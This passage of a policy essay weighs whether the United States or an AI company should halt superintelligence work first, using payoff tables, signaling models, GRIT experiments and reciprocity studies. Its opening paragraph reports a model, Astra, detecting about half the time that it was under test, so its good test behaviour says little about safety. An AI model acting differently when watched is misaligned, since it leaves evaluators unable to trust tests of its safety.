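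*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would instead use test results to trigger a pause. Whenever a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work, and other developers would pause related work once notified. They would resume when they met certain safety thresholds. No developer would have to guess its rivals' intentions before pausing, though each would still want to know that the others had complied. The tests have become less reliable since then. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's Astra model could detect about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of safety. A pause that depended on a failed test might therefore begin too late.

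### From companies to countries

The strongest argument against a company stopping alone is that less careful companies will overtake it. Within one country, a government can remove that problem by stopping all the companies at once. It can also authorise agreements between them. The Tribune asks whether American antitrust law might obstruct such agreements. That would be a problem for the second step of Plan C, a pause that several companies arrange among themselves, but not for a company that stops alone, since it needs no agreement.

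*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length Alexander's reply to Buterin, which compares stopping alone to surrender. Alexander would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms, or any country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace offers a different comparison, in which the Mexican government discovers that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it, and that a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, after defeating the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

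Pace's comparison suits a government dealing with AI companies on its own territory, because the government has police and courts and doesn't have to back the better of two dangerous groups. No authority with police and courts stands above the United States and China, so Alexander's nuclear comparison fits them better. Alexander admits that all his analogies are imperfect. This one is imperfect because a nuclear arsenal can deter an enemy, but a superintelligence that nobody controls would not protect the country that built it.

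Unlike a company, a country that stops also has ways to slow a rival. If it restricts exports of chips and the machines that make them, its lead may shrink by less than a month for every month it waits. The Berkeley professors' article in Mint lists bottlenecks besides ASML's machines, including the mirrors that only the German firm Zeiss makes for them, high-purity quartz from a few places, and refined rare earths. But China refines most of the world's rare earths, so it could retaliate.

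Habryka goes further, saying that a government should be willing to risk war to stop a foreign laboratory from building superintelligence. Alexander replies that this matters only in the small fraction of possible futures where the American government takes alignment very seriously and China's doesn't. But a country would face the choice of whether to stop alone mainly in those same futures. If they are as rare as he thinks, his objection to SURA's third demand seldom applies either.

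Some of the ways companies influence one another would work poorly between countries. In an essay that Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always become much more interested in those practices. But Chinese and American laboratories compete much less for the same people. Public resignations are also likely to put more pressure on Congress than on the Chinese leadership.

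Ambiguous evidence would be a bigger problem between governments than between companies. American companies share a labour market and a legal system, and their employees can report what they see, whereas a government can classify a project and imprison people who talk about it. Washington might then have to use satellite images, chip counts and intelligence reports that its agencies interpret differently to decide whether to continue its own halt. Restarting could also take a government longer than a company, because a law without an expiry date stays in force until legislators repeal it. Neither government has yet faced these decisions over AI, because both have so far refused to slow it through regulation, as Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* noted in November 2026.

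## What game theory says about going first and waiting

A government that stops work on superintelligence first is betting that its rival will stop too. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, shows how likely the rival must be to follow before stopping first makes sense. That threshold depends mostly on how much a country would gain by carrying on after its rival had stopped.

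### Two versions of the same choice

Each outcome can be scored by how good it is for each country. If the United States and China both stop, each gets 3. If both continue, each gets 1. A country that stops alone gets 0, and a country that continues alone gets either 4 or 2.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 3 | 0 |
| **Continue** | 4 (prisoner's dilemma) or 2 (assurance game) | 1 |

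If a country gets 4 points for continuing alone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does one point better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both stopped. If a country gets only 2 for continuing alone, the game is an assurance game, often called a stag hunt. Each country then prefers to stop if the other stops (3 against 2) and to continue if the other continues (1 against 0). An outcome is an equilibrium if neither country could do better by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both countries to continue, while the assurance game has a second equilibrium in which both stop.

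In the assurance game, the right choice depends on the probability *p* that the rival stops. Stopping yields 3 if the rival also stops and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 3*p*. Continuing yields 2 if the rival stops and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 1 + *p*. Stopping is better when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, so when *p* is more than one half. The threshold rises if being left behind is worse. If stopping alone yielded −5 instead of 0, a country would need to be about 86 percent sure that its rival would stop. An American president who feared permanent Chinese dominance could therefore sincerely want a joint halt and still refuse to stop without being nearly certain that China would too.

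Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. They assume that states mainly want to survive. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake might well assign a payoff of 4 to continuing alone.

A 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, calculates how high the risk must be for the race to be an assurance game, in which each side prefers to stop if the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Let *q* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, *W* the value of winning and *D* the size of the loss if control fails. If the rival has stopped, the expected value of building is (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* and the value of stopping is zero, so the race is an assurance game when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold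 is 10 percent. The post quotes Hunter Ash, an opponent of a halt, who thought the risk would have to be "well north of 50%", but a threshold of around 50 percent is right only if extinction is about as bad as winning is good. A commenter points out that some leaders might value winning very highly, because superintelligence could let them live for an extremely long time instead of dying of old age.

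The harm from losing the race affects how much confidence a country needs before it stops, as the −5 example shows, even though that harm doesn't appear in this formula. Proving that the race is an assurance game therefore solves only part of the problem.

### If the rival can see the first step

The threshold of one half applies when both governments choose at the same time. Suppose instead that China can watch the United States stop before deciding what to do. If China has the assurance payoffs, it will follow, because 3 is better than 2. If it has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it will continue. The expected American payoff from stopping first is therefore 3 times the probability that China has the assurance payoffs. If the United States continues, China does too, and the American payoff is 1. Going first is worthwhile if that probability is more than one third.

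A continuation condition can lower the threshold much further. Suppose the United States resumes as soon as it sees that China hasn't followed, and the lost time reduces its payoff from 1 to 0.8 instead of 0. It then needs only a 9 percent chance that China will reciprocate. This figure depends on American inspectors noticing quickly and on the lead being large enough to absorb the delay. But even with these assumptions, each government would rather go second, because the follower gets the same 3 without the risk.

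### Repeated play

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a country that stops developing superintelligence does worse than if it had continued, whatever its rival does. Repeated play can change this, because each country can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. In the simplest such strategy, tit-for-tat, a country stops in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move.

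With the payoffs in which continuing alone earns 4, a country that breaks the truce once against a tit-for-tat rival gets 4 instead of 3. To restore the truce, it must stop in the next round while its rival punishes it by continuing, and so gets 0 instead of 3. Because it gains one point now and loses three in the next round, cheating leaves it worse off on average if the chance of another round is more than one third. A country that cheats and never returns to the truce is also worse off under that condition. But if both sides know which round will be the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first.

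The race to superintelligence may have few rounds. Suppose a country could win the whole contest by continuing alone for one round, and that winning were worth 40. If it expected ten rounds of mutual restraint, it would get 30 by keeping to the restraint and 40 by breaking it. Its rival could not punish it afterwards, because the contest would already be decided. Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, expects this and thinks "breakout" from any agreement would be too easy.

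*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries in which nobody knows which round will be decisive. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one, and threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does. In each round there is a fixed chance that one of them develops AGI, which ends the game. Until then, both benefit from ordinary progress in AI.

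The threat works when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any particular round, provided that the countries gain more in the meantime from going slowly together than from racing. As arrival becomes more likely, being first matters more and the threat deters less. The model keeps the probability of arrival constant, but it probably rises as the technology improves. A first step that relies on repeated play is therefore more likely to work early, while both governments still expect to deal with each other for years. Abraham and colleagues also don't give either country the option of stopping. One of them always builds AGI eventually, so the results apply more to a slowdown than to a ban.

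### Steps that reassure a rival

Governments seldom know which payoffs their rival has. Here, a state is trustworthy if it has the assurance payoffs and would rather join a halt than exploit one, and untrustworthy if it has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Kydd (2000) concluded in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that two trustworthy states can recognise each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

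Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe his model as a two-round game with smaller stakes in the first round. Suppose that the United States and China each see a 20 percent chance that the other is trustworthy, well short of the 50 percent they would need for a full halt. They might begin with a partial halt, perhaps covering only the largest training runs. The payoffs from this partial halt would be some fraction of those in the table.

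At full stakes, a trustworthy state would get 0.6 on average (3 × 0.2) by stopping in the first round and 1.2 (2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) by continuing, so stopping would lower its average first-round payoff by 0.6. Stopping would also give it a 20 percent chance of raising its second-round payoff from 1 to 3, an average gain of 0.4. It will therefore take the first step only if the first round's stakes are less than two thirds of those of the full halt.

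An untrustworthy state gives up more by stopping, because it passes up the chance to exploit its rival at once. At full stakes, it would give up 1.0. Pretending to be trustworthy would give it a 20 percent chance of deceiving a trusting rival in the second round and getting 4 instead of 1, an expected gain of 0.6, so it will pretend if the stakes are below 60 percent of the full halt's. A first step is fully convincing only if its stakes are between 60 and 67 percent. Officials in Beijing would learn little from a much smaller step, and a much larger one would be too dangerous for Washington to take.

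Offensive realists, scholars who believe that states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that a suitable middle range often exists. Kydd argues that one always does, however low trust is, and that less trust calls for a smaller first step. His argument works with the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use, in which an untrustworthy state gains no more from deceiving its rival in the second round than a trustworthy one gains from cooperating. It may not hold if the payoff from deception is larger. In the example, raising that payoff from 4 to 5 would make an untrustworthy state willing to take any step below 80 percent, including every step a trustworthy state would be willing to take.

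The prize for building superintelligence first might be enormous. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a related question, whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that an aggressive government might behave well for years and then break its word once it had a decisive advantage. They add that even an honest signal may go out of date, because new people take office or power changes the people already there. They are more hopeful about rivals who doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, who should need less reassurance. Similarly, each side would probably find it easier to believe that the other is sincere about a halt before either sees a decisive advantage within reach.

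Even when a suitable step exists, countries may not take it. Kydd's model always has another equilibrium in which both sides continue in both rounds because neither expects the other to signal. Kydd sets this equilibrium aside, arguing that states with enough trust would choose the better outcome. However, Yoder and Haynes found less cooperation in a laboratory test than his theory predicts.

### Offers and mutual pledges

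An offer of "we will stop if you stop" requires no sacrifice, so it reveals little about the country making it. In the example, if the rival refuses, that country still gets the payoff of 1 it would have had anyway. An untrustworthy government can therefore make the same offer, hoping its rival will stop while it carries on and gets a payoff of 4.

*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* shows that a leader's statement of intent can be informative when businesses make expensive changes because they expect cooperation. If a president announced a conditional halt and investors immediately moved their money out of new data centres, an insincere president would have damaged American AI companies before gaining anything from China. If investors thought the announcement was a bluff, they would leave their money where it was, and the president would again lose nothing by making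 the offer.

A pledge that binds both countries is much stronger than an offer. Suppose each passes a law that takes effect automatically at the same moment as the other's, and inspectors can quickly detect and stop cheating. Neither country can then continue alone, so each chooses only between both stopping, which gives it 3, and both continuing, which gives it 1. Even governments in a prisoner's dilemma would agree to this pledge, whereas a government that took a first step in a one-round prisoner's dilemma would get 0. This is the best theoretical argument for stopping together.

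The wording of the pledges still matters. Two governments that each promise to stop once the other has stopped can keep waiting, with a payoff of 1 each, without breaking their word. The assurance game has the same two equilibria with or without these promises, so the promises don't determine which one the countries reach. They could avoid the deadlock by agreeing that both will halt on June 1 unless one withdraws beforehand. Doing nothing would then lead to a halt instead of more waiting, although either side could still withdraw on May 31.

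Requiring more countries to ratify makes waiting more likely. If a treaty needs ten specific states instead of five, each still 90 percent likely to ratify independently of the others, its chance of taking effect falls from 59 percent to about 35. For the treaty to have a 90 percent chance, each state would have to be about 99 percent likely to ratify. If one state were only 50 percent likely to ratify and the other nine were 90 percent likely, the treaty's chance would be 19 percent.

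If all ten did whatever the first one did, the chance would be 90 percent, but states may also hold back because others have, as some later treaties that waited for named states illustrate. A drafter has more control over the rule for when the treaty takes effect. If any eight of the ten were enough, it would take effect 93 percent of the time. A ban on superintelligence could hardly begin without the United States and China, but if it required both of them and any six of the other eight, the chance would still be 78 percent. Most of the remaining 22 percent chance of failure would come from requiring those two states.

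### When one country's effort lowers another's

A first step can achieve less than intended even when nobody cheats. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied countries that share the harm from pollution and found that if one country cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires, the others have reason to cut less. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, explains that each country cuts its emissions until a further cut would cost it more than the cleaner environment is worth to it, and that a further cut is worth less the more other countries cut.

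If the first country cuts ten extra tonnes and the second responds by cutting five fewer, total emissions fall by five. In Hoel's basic case, the total falls by less than the first country's extra cut, but he found that it may rise in other circumstances. He concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmentalists to press their government to cut emissions alone.

Similarly, if American companies slowed down and published more safety research, Chinese companies might do less of it themselves. Chinese leaders might also think the world had become safe enough for China to go a little faster. But in the assurance game, a rival's restraint encourages a country to stop, because a country that stops loses one point if its rival continues and gains one if its rival stops too. China's response to an American halt would therefore depend on why it was building advanced AI. If it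 was racing mainly because it feared the United States, it would have less reason to continue. A desire for profits would still give it reason to race.

### A moratorium in each country's own interest

In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues published a model in which a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest. Two countries choose once, at the same time, whether to race or pause. A country that wins without a catastrophe gets a payoff of 1. The chance of a catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced, a figure the researchers base on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if the winner paused. A catastrophe would harm both countries equally, and both agree about how bad it would be.

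Four quantities determine the outcome. *C* is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, so the loser gets 1 − *W* if there is no catastrophe. Δ is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. When both sides make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) and the laggard with probability 1 − *P*.

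A country should pause, if its rival pauses, when *C* is at least

(*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

If its rival races, it should still pause when *C* is at least

(0.85*W*/0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Here *P* is the country's chance of winning when it and its rival make the same choice, and *B*, which equals 0.15/σ, represents the speed gained by racing. The second threshold is higher because a country that pauses while its rival races is much more likely to lose.

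The table applies these formulas to one case that Roussel and colleagues consider, in which the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1).

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Two equal countries | One country ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

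For equal countries, the exact thresholds for *C* are about 1.6 and 8.9. Between these values, the countries are in an assurance game, in which two worried governments can still race because each expects the other to. If one country has a lead of 0.2, it pauses alone once *C* passes about 1.35, and the laggard follows once *C* passes 3.6.

This implies that the leading country should go first. If *C* is 5, the United States should pause whatever China does, and China's best reply is to pause too, so neither has a reason to wait. But the American lead makes China harder to persuade, since an equal rival would join a pause at a *C* of 1.6. This does not support Noahpinion's claim that a comfortable American lead encourages Chinese cooperation. Roussel and colleagues do not explain how to convert Δ into months, so it is hard to tell which column describes the present.

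More uncertainty about the technology favours a pause. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the value of *C* at which equal countries should pause, even against a racing rival, from 8.9 to about 2.2. A smaller prize also favours a pause, but less strongly. With *W* at 0.7 and σ at 0.1, the threshold is 5.9. Roussel and colleagues argue that restraint is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI, and they cite open letters, American polls and new government safety institutes. Little of this evidence concerns Chinese leaders. If progress also convinces governments that superintelligence is achievable, they will lose some of the uncertainty that favours a pause.

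A larger weakness of the model as a guide to a ban is that a country that pauses can still win. When both countries pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely, and a leader that is ahead by 0.2 still wins 62 percent of the time when it pauses and its rival races. The "pause" is therefore closer to slow and careful development than to a prohibition. If stopping instead meant giving up all chance of winning, a country whose rival raced would face a 15 percent risk of catastrophe whether or not it stopped, and by stopping it would only lose its own chance of a safe victory. With *W* at 1, it would always do better to race, however terrible the catastrophe.

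Abraham and colleagues and the LessWrong post both find in their models that holding back is never worthwhile against a rival that is certain to race. The case for a first step therefore depends on the chance that the rival will change course, or on being able to resume racing in time.

### If leaders disagree about the danger

Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for future work, but their thresholds can be applied to each country separately. Suppose the United States is ahead by 0.2, American leaders put *C* at 5 and Chinese leaders put it at 2. It is then rational for the United States to take the first step and pause, but China races anyway. If Chinese leaders had also put *C* at 5, both countries would have paused.

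Suppose that the countries are equal, with *C* still at 5 for American leaders and at 1 for Chinese leaders. China will race whatever the United States does. The Americans would pause only if China did too, so if they know what the Chinese believe, they will also race. Greater alarm in Washington alone changes nothing unless it raises the American *C* to about 8.9, the level that justifies stopping without China when the countries are equal.

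Leaders may also misjudge each other. If both governments privately put *C* at 5 but each thinks the other is unconcerned, both will race. Sharing evidence about the danger could then achieve more than promises. Abraham and colleagues accordingly stress the need for a shared assessment of the risks as well as verification.

A first step can sometimes supply evidence that persuades others to follow. Brandt changes Hoel's model so that one country can learn that cutting emissions is cheap, while others can't check what it has learned. If costs are the same everywhere, its extra cuts show the others that they too can cut cheaply, and they respond by cutting more. A government that halted profitable AI projects because of its own test results might persuade its rival in the same way, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger both. The signal from an American halt would be weaker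 if Chinese officials thought the problem lay only in American systems.

Brandt also warns that when several countries estimate how others will respond, the one with the most optimistic estimate is the most likely to go first. That estimate is also the most likely to be too optimistic.

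## Experiments and statistical studies of reciprocity

Whether a first step is worth taking depends on how often rivals reciprocate, and game theorists take that probability as given. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure something like it in the laboratory, and political scientists have looked for it in diplomatic records. Much of the laboratory work began as a test of Charles Osgood's Cold War plan, GRIT (Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction).

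### Osgood's rules

Osgood thought the arms race itself gave grounds for hope. He made this case to Tocsin, a student group at Harvard, as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). The United States and the Soviet Union had answered each other's build-up with more weapons, so they might also answer restraint with restraint. He called his plan "an arms race in reverse". Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six rules from his 1962 book:

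- Announce each step publicly before taking it, describe it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the other side to respond in some form.
- Keep up the initiatives for a considerable time, even if no response comes at once or tension rises elsewhere.
- Match the risk of the steps to how far the opponent has reciprocated.
- Vary the steps, using science, trade and law as well as weapons.
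- Don't let the opponent predict the field, place or time of a step before the announcement.
- Be sincere, because allies and enemies will soon notice if you are not.

Osgood also wanted the country taking these steps to remain able to defend itself and retaliate. According to the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, his plan called for each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. Sarah Bidgood, who studies nuclear nonproliferation, writes that a longer list of criteria Osgood published in 1980 puts much more emphasis on protecting the country's security.

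GRIT differs from both an unconditional stop and a halt that lapses on a fixed date. A country using GRIT invites a response without demanding one. If none comes, it keeps taking low-risk steps but does not move to riskier ones. The AI Futures Project's August plan partly resembles GRIT, since American regulators would tighten their limits if China adopted similar rules. A complete halt to frontier training fits less well, because the United States, with a lead of six or seven months, could not keep one up for "a considerable time" without falling behind. Osgood's rules suit smaller measures, such as admitting outside inspectors or forbidding only the largest training runs.

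Bidgood cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, who points out that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who reciprocates on minor matters will do so when the stakes and the temptation are higher. In Kydd's model, this is because even an untrustworthy government can reciprocate a small gesture without giving up much.

### Tests against a programmed opponent

A plan like Osgood's is hard to test on real conflicts. As Abbink observes in *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, no two wars differ in only one respect, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of a single factor. In a laboratory, they can change the opponent's strategy and keep everything else the same. Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick published an early test of Osgood's proposal, *Inducing Trust*, in 1968. Pilisuk had helped to develop a version of the prisoner's dilemma that resembled an arms race. Players chose how far to cooperate,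 not just whether to, and researchers could add features such as converting missiles or inspecting the other side.

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold, who reviewed the research on GRIT in 1978, also ran several of the experiments. That year, Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one of four programs:

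- GRIT stated its general intention, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent when players exploited it.
- A competitive program made similar announcements but used them to deceive.
- Tit-for-tat played without any announcements.
- A control program cooperated half the time.

GRIT produced more cooperation than any of the other three programs, among both groups and individuals. The difference disappeared toward the end of the last ten rounds, in which all four programs cooperated every time without announcing it. Players who had faced the other programs may have gradually come to trust a partner that always cooperated, or those who had faced GRIT may have begun to take advantage of such a partner. The samples were small, averaging eight groups per program.

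Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors. Everyone played ten rounds against an opponent that cooperated half the time. For the next ten rounds, the opponent switched to GRIT, tit-for-tat or constant cooperation. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT, and the competitors' response is the most relevant result for a ban. Constant cooperation, the closest of the three to an unconditional stop, did not work even with the cooperators. Other laboratory studies have also found that players exploit unconditional kindness in most games, except those that encourage them to start by cooperating.

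The competitors also rated people in general as more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did. The competitors still responded to GRIT, which is encouraging if hardliners in Washington and Beijing think this way about each other. Stone et al. (1996), in *Response of Cooperators and Competitors in a Simulated Arms-Race*, found the same with 40 players. But all 40 faced GRIT, so the experiment can't show whether another strategy would have done as well.

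In Lindskold's 1978 experiment, GRIT included announcements and tit-for-tat did not, so it is unclear whether the announcements or the moves made the difference. *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz 1991) varied the two separately. Eighty people, half of them women, played a game with six levels of cooperation, which Betz described to them as an arms race. Some faced GRIT and others tit-for-tat, either with or without communication. GRIT produced more cooperation than tit-for-tat overall, and GRIT with communication produced the most. Explicit communication also made players less likely to deceive the GRIT opponent.

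However, players took advantage of GRIT more often than of tit-for-tat, and Betz concluded that GRIT might need changes to prevent this. One obvious change is to mix in tit-for-tat, but when 120 people played the same kind of game, the mixture did no better than GRIT alone. A country that chooses GRIT over tit-for-tat should therefore expect a better chance of joint restraint, but also to be taken advantage of more often.

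Firmness before the first step may help. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976) asked 60 women to threaten an opponent with a ten-point penalty for not cooperating. When a player imposed the penalty, the opponent could take 0, 5, 10 or 20 points from her in return. The opponent then began making honest promises to cooperate. At first, players who had lost ten points responded more cooperatively than those who had lost five or 20, though the advantage faded. In a doctoral thesis, Santa Barbara (1972) similarly found that pairs who reached high levels of cooperation had combined cooperative signals with firmness. These findings modestly support Goldstein and Salib's idea of threatening to throttle Chinese AI before offering a deal, provided that the threat is proportionate and the promise to drop it is honest.

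### What a small game leaves out

A mistake in these experiments does little harm. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a player who cooperates once while the opponent doesn't loses one point, and 30 rounds of joint cooperation would earn 90. A government that stopped work on superintelligence while its rival went on to build it might never get another chance. The experiments show that people recognise a sincere announcement and often reciprocate, which is useful evidence about steps that a country can safely repeat. They don't measure how often a government would pass up a decisive victory.

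The game in Pilisuk's *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (1984) was closer to that danger. Players could ask to inspect the other side's weapons before a move, refuse such requests, or launch a "sudden death" surprise attack. Pilisuk studied how players used inspections to communicate their intentions. Inspections of data centres might also serve this purpose, since a government that readily admits inspectors shows something about its intentions even before they count its chips.

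Governments are groups, and groups are harder to persuade to cooperate than individuals are. A summary of psychological research on Grantome, a database of research grants, reports that two people who play repeatedly usually cooperate a great deal, while two groups usually compete, even though this leaves both groups worse off. Groups distrust each other more than individuals do, and their members support one another in acting selfishly. Lindskold and Collins found that GRIT worked on groups, but the groups believed they were playing against an individual. They did not test GRIT between two groups suspicious of each other, which is the situation American and Chinese officials would face.

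### Leaders and conditional promises in groups

Economists have studied both one-sided and conditional designs in public goods games, in which all players share the benefit of what each contributes. Suppose four players have ten dollars each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. A player who puts in a dollar gets back only 50 cents. If all four contribute everything, each finishes with 20 dollars. If only one does, that player finishes with five dollars and the others with 15 each.

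In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power*, Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007) let one member of each group contribute before the rest. Groups contributed more with such a leader than when everyone chose at once, and they contributed most when the leader could exclude people from the group. It made little difference whether one person led throughout or the members took turns. When the players had to agree on having a leader, only a minority of groups managed it, even though groups with a leader did much better.

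One country cannot easily exclude another. Export controls on chips would only partly exclude China, and nobody could exclude it from the greater safety that other countries' restraint would bring. An American first step would therefore resemble leadership without the power to exclude, which raised contributions by less.

In *The binary conditional contribution mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (2018), Reischmann and Oechssler tested a rule that let each player offer to contribute if at least a chosen number of players, including that player, did so. The largest group whose conditions were all met then had to contribute. For example, if five players chose the numbers 2, 3, 3, 5 and 5, all five would contribute. If one of the last two refused, the first three would still contribute, because none of them required more than three contributors. Players contributed more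 under this rule than in the ordinary public goods game.

This rule avoids a fault of treaties that require named states to ratify, because a player who says "only if everyone does" can keep himself out but can't stop the others from going ahead. It would help less with superintelligence, because the United States and China are each likely to require the other to join, however many other states do. In the laboratory, a computer also carried out every promise as soon as its condition was met. Two governments would need another way to make their pledges take effect together, and to check that they had.

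Conditional promises may also work better if they are the same for everyone. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (2021), Schmidt and Ockenfels had people negotiate contributions to a public good that benefited some of them more than others. In one version, each person negotiated an individual commitment, as countries did under the Paris climate agreement. Another version used a common commitment tailored to each person's situation, and a third used a single minimum for everyone. The uniform minimum led to the most cooperation with or without enforcement, but enforcement increased cooperation more under the uniform minimum than in the other two versions.

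Under a uniform rule, each negotiator can ask more of everyone by accepting more himself. In an AI treaty, the rule could be a single limit on training runs for the United States and China, as MIRI proposes. Chinese negotiators may object that a common limit would preserve any advantage American companies already had. The experiment included differences in costs and benefits, but not the fear that one player would use its advantage to dominate the rest.

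These studies don't settle whether a leader or a conditional rule does better, since Güth and colleagues tested the first and Reischmann and Oechssler the second, each against simultaneous voluntary contributions. Leading by example needs no formal mechanism, but conditional rules protect each contributor better if someone can enforce them.

### What governments did in the news

Patchen's *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (1987) reviewed laboratory experiments, computer simulations and research on relations between countries. In both the laboratory and international studies, the policy that generally worked was to reciprocate most of the time and use unilateral initiatives to escape periods when both sides were competing. On this evidence, a first step is a way to restart reciprocity when it has stalled, and a country that takes one should then go back to matching what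 its rival does.

The international studies rely on event data. Researchers collect news reports of what one government said or did to another, then score each event on a scale from hostile to friendly. Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* uses such records from about forty years of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China to examine whether governments behave as advocates of cooperative initiatives assume.

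Their statistical method, vector autoregression, predicts each country's behaviour from its own past behaviour and that of the others. A made-up example shows how it separates habit from reciprocity. Suppose that when either country is unusually friendly one month, half of that extra friendliness carries over into its own behaviour the next month, and its rival becomes friendlier by a fifth of the original amount. If the United States makes a surprise gesture worth ten points, China's score rises by two the next month. Once both countries have finished responding to each other, the United States has been about 24 points friendlier in total and China about ten. China has reciprocated, but has matched only 40 percent of the American effort.

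Goldstein and Freeman found a fairly stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity in the conduct of all three powers. The connections were complex and uneven, and dealings between two of the countries could affect the third. The reciprocity is encouraging for anyone planning a first step, but routine means that a government will continue much of what it was already doing. A Chinese ministry with a budget and a plan for building data centres might take longer to change course than an American lead would last.

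Reciprocity also occurs outside superpower relations. Using computer-coded events from 12 pairs of states and other actors, *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* found it in nearly all the pairs that were in sustained conflict. *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* (2018) looked for it worldwide with a different method, testing whether the history of one country's actions contains traces of another's. It found reciprocity between many pairs of countries, though in some pairs influence was stronger in one direction.

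Two governments may become friendlier at the same time because both fear the same crisis, and a statistical model can mistake this for reciprocity. Leaders also tend to make gestures when they expect a good reception, so the gestures on record probably succeeded more often than gestures made at random would have. The causes of the improvement in Soviet-American relations at the end of the Cold War, for example, are hard to separate. Statistical models of those relations from 1948 to 1989 attribute much of the improvement to Mikhail Gorbachev's coming to power. This made unilateral Soviet initiatives possible, but hostile behaviour overwhelmed their effect.

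The scores are also averages over many ordinary events, such as visits, protests, trade deals and threats. A country could reciprocate nearly every ordinary friendly gesture and still refuse to give up a weapon that it expected to be decisive. The data can show that Chinese governments have responded to American conduct, but they include no case of either country giving up a technology that its leaders thought would make it supreme.

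### Whether voters want a condition

A government that stops first also needs support at home. Most of the relevant survey research concerns climate change, where opponents have long argued that voters won't accept sacrifices that other countries refuse to make. Tingley and Tomz (2014), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, asked people in the United States and 25 other countries about two kinds of reciprocity. They found little public enthusiasm for the first, in which a country limits its use of fossil fuels if and only if others do the same. There was significant support for the second, in which countries keep limiting their own emissions but use other issues to pressure those that don't, for example through economic sanctions.

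Early surveys about climate agreements found that people valued broad participation, but several newer ones suggest that support for costly climate policies does not depend much on what other countries contribute. In *Domestic provision of global public goods*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2022) ran survey experiments in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for a ban. They found that other countries' behaviour affects public opinion only under some conditions.

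A pledge can also influence voters in the country it is aimed at. In three experiments across ten major carbon-emitting countries, *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* found that only unconditional pledges made people abroad more willing to support ambitious policies. Governments asking for money or technology won foreign support only when they combined a conditional pledge with an ambitious unconditional one. There were good reasons to expect conditional pledges to help, since they show foreign voters that a larger deal is available, and a leader who makes one in public may suffer politically for going back on it. Given these findings, an American offer to stop if China stops may do little to win over the Chinese public, and Chinese leaders are less exposed to public opinion than elected ones anyway.

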